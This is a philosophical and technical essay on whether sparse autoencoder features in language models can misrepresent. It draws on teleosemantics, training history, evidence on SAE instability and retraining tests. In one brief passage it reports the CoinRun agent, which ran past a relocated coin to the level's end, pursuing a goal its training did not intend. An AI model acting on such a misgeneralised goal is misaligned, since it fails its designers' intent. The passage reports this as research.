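Take the earlier example of 90 passages about horses and 10 about cows at night. Let $g$ scale the feature's effect on later layers, and suppose that raising $g$ lowers the loss at a rate of 0.4 on each horse passage and raises it at a rate of 1.6 on each cow passage. Then

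$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = 90\times(-0.4) + 10\times 1.6 = -20$$

The derivative is negative, so training strengthens the feature. This happens because of the feature's activity on horses, despite its activity on cows, so the activity on cows can count as an error under a historical theory.

Natural selection works on a population of organisms that reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. That difference matters less to teleosemantic theorists who already count learning in an individual animal as selection.

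### Doubts about selection inside a network

Readers of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raised two doubts about applying this idea to features. One is that selection pressure applies to the network as a whole and not necessarily to its components. This is partly resolved by the fact that gradient descent updates each weight using that weight's own derivative. But the derivative depends on all the other weights. If later layers already cancel the horse feature's effect on cow passages, its activity there no longer raises the loss, so training creates no pressure to remove it. The feature and the correction together may then have the function of indicating horses, although the feature alone might not.

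Features also differ from weights, because a feature is a direction that many weights contribute to, and each of those weights contributes to other directions too. Even if every weight has a function, we need a further argument to show that a particular direction has one.

The second doubt is that training may never have penalised the error. The reader who raised it imagined that none of his ancestors had ever seen a cow at night. If so, there would have been no selection against a horse state that also responds to such cows. His response to this cow would also have the same origin as his response to any particular horse, since both are side effects of a state that helped his ancestors deal with earlier animals.

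A teleosemantic theorist can reply that those earlier animals were horses, but they were also all "horses or cows at night", just as every fly in the frog's history was a "fly or flying pig". So it matters whether the training data contained the supposed errors. If the corpus included Catalan and the French feature made predictions worse on Catalan text, that is evidence against the disjunctive label. If the corpus included no Catalan, the only reason left to reject the disjunctive label is that "French" better explains why the feature formed.

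The same reader suggested defining function by future selection. Suppose he sees a cow at night and tells a friend that he saw a horse. The friend points out the horns, and from then on cows at night no longer activate his horse state. Under this definition, the state's earlier response to the cow was a malfunction. If future selection instead favours responding to both animals, he would call the state a horse-or-cow-at-night detector. This proposal reverses what *Forward-Looking Content* calls the "backward-looking" approach of teleosemantics.

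The proposal has a practical advantage, because a researcher can continue training the model on passages about cows at night and see whether the feature stops firing on them. But a model whose weights never change again has no future selection. And if two companies fine-tune copies of one model on different texts, the same activation could be a malfunction in one copy and correct in the other before either company starts training.

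### Whether the content is about horses or about words

All of this assumes that training rewarded the network for detecting horses. But pre-training, the first and longest stage, directly rewards only predicting words.

Fintan Mallory's work starts from a simpler system. Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, was one of the first widely used methods for making embeddings, vectors that stand for words. In one version, the model learns a vector $v_w$ for each word $w$ by predicting which words $c$ appear near it:

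$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c^{\top} v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'}^{\top} v_w)}$$

Here $u_c$ is a second vector for $c$, used when $c$ appears as a neighbour. The vector for "horse" therefore depends on how often words like "saddle" and "mane" appear near it, and the model is trained only on text.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based teleosemantic theory to a word-embedding algorithm. He classifies embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe a situation and direct a response to it. He argues that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. He also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the features of a large language model.

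If it does carry over, "horse" is shorthand for something like "words that go with horses are likely to come next". This longer label can still be wrong. Both labels are false when the passage about the cow continues with "udder". But if the narrator mistakes a cow for a horse and the passage continues with "mane", "horse" is false of the animal while the longer label is true of the text.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It argues that the features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's ratings of the model's outputs. The paper denies that understanding requires representing the world, so it doesn't conclude that the models lack understanding.

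The theories that gave different answers about the frog also seem to give different answers here. Under Shea's rule, the content is the correlation that directly explains success. A correlation with horses helps the model predict words only because texts about horses contain certain words, so the rule gives content about words. Artiga's method selects the property that explains why the others occur together. Horses explain why "mane", "saddle" and "stable" appear in the same texts, so his method could give "horse", provided that facts about animals count among the causes of the model's success. Training history can therefore exclude cows at night from the label without settling whether it is about animals or text.

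### Functions that come from use

Functions might also come from the purposes for which people build networks. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes "deployment functions". On this proposal, a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

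According to the abstract, Hurshman (2024) objects that engineers don't know what the components of a neural network do, so their intentions can't give those components functions. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but on this account the minerals had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

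Deployment functions suit researchers who want to know how a feature contributes to a model's present tasks. Researchers can gather evidence for these functions by ablating the feature on those tasks, without any record of training. But a public model can have thousands of uses. A feature that fires on all large farm animals might help one company's chatbot identify horses and another's estimate the price of hay. Its label would then have to specify the use, whereas a site like Neuronpedia publishes labels for a model without specifying one.

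### The two histories of an SAE feature

An SAE feature has a second training history, because researchers train the SAE on the activations of a finished network. This training rewards the SAE for reconstructing those activations accurately with few active features, not for predicting the next word. The function of an SAE's horse unit is therefore to help reconstruct those activations.

If this unit fires on a cow at night when the network's activations don't contain the horse direction, the SAE has malfunctioned, not the network. The network also never used the SAE's output during its own training, so on a consumer-based theory, that training could have given a function only to the network's own direction.

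Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, expect a theory of content for neural networks to identify which internal states are the vehicles. SAEs don't provide a stable list of candidates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initial weights. They paired features across the two SAEs by the similarity of their directions. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

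Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of features were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same Pythia layer. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, only 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Older ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs.

Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better labels on average, but some unshared features also had good labels. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A good score therefore doesn't show that a second SAE would contain the feature.

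Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead. They used the same 0.7 threshold to compare SAEs trained on smaller samples with the same model's reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of features that matched the reference for Gemma-2-2B.

| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
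|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data, and label scores showed no consistent trend. In one loosely matched pair, the first feature's label was about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code.

These figures may overstate how reproducible the features are. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, both features have the same index number. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so the comparison probably leaves out the differences that Paulo and Belrose measured.

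Unshared features need not be noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that such features carry little of the signal but lie in groups of directions that do recur across SAEs. An SAE may therefore divide a real part of the network's activity arbitrarily. The division also depends on the SAE's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some captured information the smaller SAE had missed, and others could replace features it already had.

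A researcher could use this instability to test a disjunctive label. If the French feature fires on Catalan in one SAE but its counterparts in eight others don't, the response to Catalan is probably an artifact of that SAE. If all nine fire on Catalan, the response probably comes from the network, though the network could still be misclassifying Catalan as French.

An SAE can have a training history even when the network it is trained on has none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels' fuzzing scores overlapped with those for the trained model. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

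In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they mostly remained tied to one or a few. A simple feature in a trained model may still be useful, since the network can learn to use something it already detected by chance before training.

A reader of the dialogue proposed that a representation is a correspondence caused by some optimisation process. This excludes coincidences, such as a novelist's invented murder that happens to match a real one. Applying the proposal to SAE features requires specifying which optimisation process counts. For example, the only optimisation behind a French unit in an untrained network is the SAE's training.

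### Retraining with the properties separated

Researchers can retrain a network on different data, whereas biologists can't rerun the frog's evolution with inedible flies. One version of the test removes one kind of text from the training corpus. The table gives the expected results for the two invented features whose labels contain "or".

| Texts removed before retraining | French feature that fires on Catalan by mistake | Feature for tide tables and wedding vows |
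|---|---|---|
| Catalan, or wedding vows | Forms, and still fires on Catalan | Forms for tide tables, with no reason to fire on vows |
| French, or tide tables | Doesn't form for French | Can still form for vows |

The first row is more useful. If the French feature fires on Catalan although the network was never trained on any, the benefit of detecting Catalan can't explain why the feature formed. The second row is harder to interpret, because a network trained on enough Catalan may form a Catalan feature that fires on French by mistake.

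The other version changes the training data to separate two properties that always occur together there. For the recipe feature, researchers would remove "Serves 4" from half the recipes and add it to car manuals, retrain the network, and check whether the feature responds to recipes or to that line. Testing the original network on such texts would show only what the feature responds to now.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran experiments on image classifiers that were close to this second version. They generated pictures of objects with controlled shape, colour and texture. In some training sets, shape and colour always went together, so either was enough to give the right answer. They then trained simple decoders to recover each property from a layer's activations.

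The networks learned one property better than the other. Decoders recovered colour almost perfectly from one type of network, AlexNet, but recovered shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. When shape and texture varied together, the networks learned shape better. When the properties varied independently, training the networks to classify shape made it easier to recover and partly suppressed the other properties.

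The order of preference matched how easily decoders could recover the properties from an untrained network. In Sober's toy, the size of the holes determines which property of the balls matters. Here, colour and shape predicted the right answer equally well, so the network's architecture and initial weights seem to have determined which one it used. Someone who knew only the training data could not have predicted which it would be. In other experiments, an easy property partly suppressed a harder one that predicted the answer better, so a network does not always learn the best predictor in the data.

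Networks sometimes represent both of two properties that occur together. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) represented such properties as perpendicular directions. Those networks had to reproduce every property in their input, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's classifiers needed only one of the two.

An older example of the same ambiguity in behaviour comes from the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Its training record was consistent with both goals, which could be told apart only on the new levels.

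The test would be harder to apply to labels, which describe single features, because Hermann and Lampinen examined whole layers. To correct a label, a researcher would have to find the same feature in the retrained network, but even two SAEs trained on the same network may share less than half of their features. Changing the corpus also changes which features are useful for the network to learn. If half of the recipes lack "Serves 4", the new network may learn two features where the old one had one, and neither would show which property the old feature formed to detect.

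### Tracing features through training

Cheaper methods follow a single training run. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it learns, and look for the same feature in each. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that matching features between separately trained SAEs is error-prone, so it fits one dictionary of features to all the checkpoints at once. This approach comes from the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses to follow linguistic features through pre-training. Each feature has a separate decoder direction $d_i^{(c)}$ for each checkpoint $c$. For two checkpoints, the quantity

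$$\frac{\lVert d_i^{(2)}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{(1)}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{(2)}\rVert}$$

is near 1 if feature $i$ belongs mainly to the later checkpoint, near 0 if it belongs mainly to the earlier one, and about 0.5 if both have it equally.

Training history can show when a feature appeared, but the timing alone does not explain why. If a feature appears soon after the model begins to predict French well, detecting French may have caused the improvement or merely accompanied it.

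*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for causes by estimating how individual training texts affect a neuron, an attention head or an SAE feature. It adapts a technique called influence functions. If $m$ measures some aspect of the feature's behaviour, the usual estimate of how $m$ would change if a training text $z$ counted slightly more is

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta m^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_z$$

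where $L_z$ is the loss on that text and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total loss. The paper checks its estimates by removing or adding texts during pre-training, so it includes a form of the retraining test for individual components.

One could apply this method directly to the French feature. Let $m$ be the feature's average activity on short pieces of Catalan. If French training texts increase $m$ and Catalan texts decrease it, training on Catalan was correcting the activity on Catalan, which supports the label "French". If Catalan texts increase $m$, training on them reinforced that activity, which supports the disjunctive label. The estimate is least informative when the corpus contains no Catalan, just as the ancestors never saw a cow at night.

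No published study appears to have used retraining or data attribution in this way to correct a feature's label. Researchers sometimes do the reverse and use existing labels as evidence about training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares a base model with versions fine-tuned to have a particular quirk. It takes the labels of active features from Neuronpedia, and a language model judges whether each label is relevant to the quirk. If a label is too broad, fine-tuning could therefore seem to have strengthened a concept that the feature doesn't respond to.
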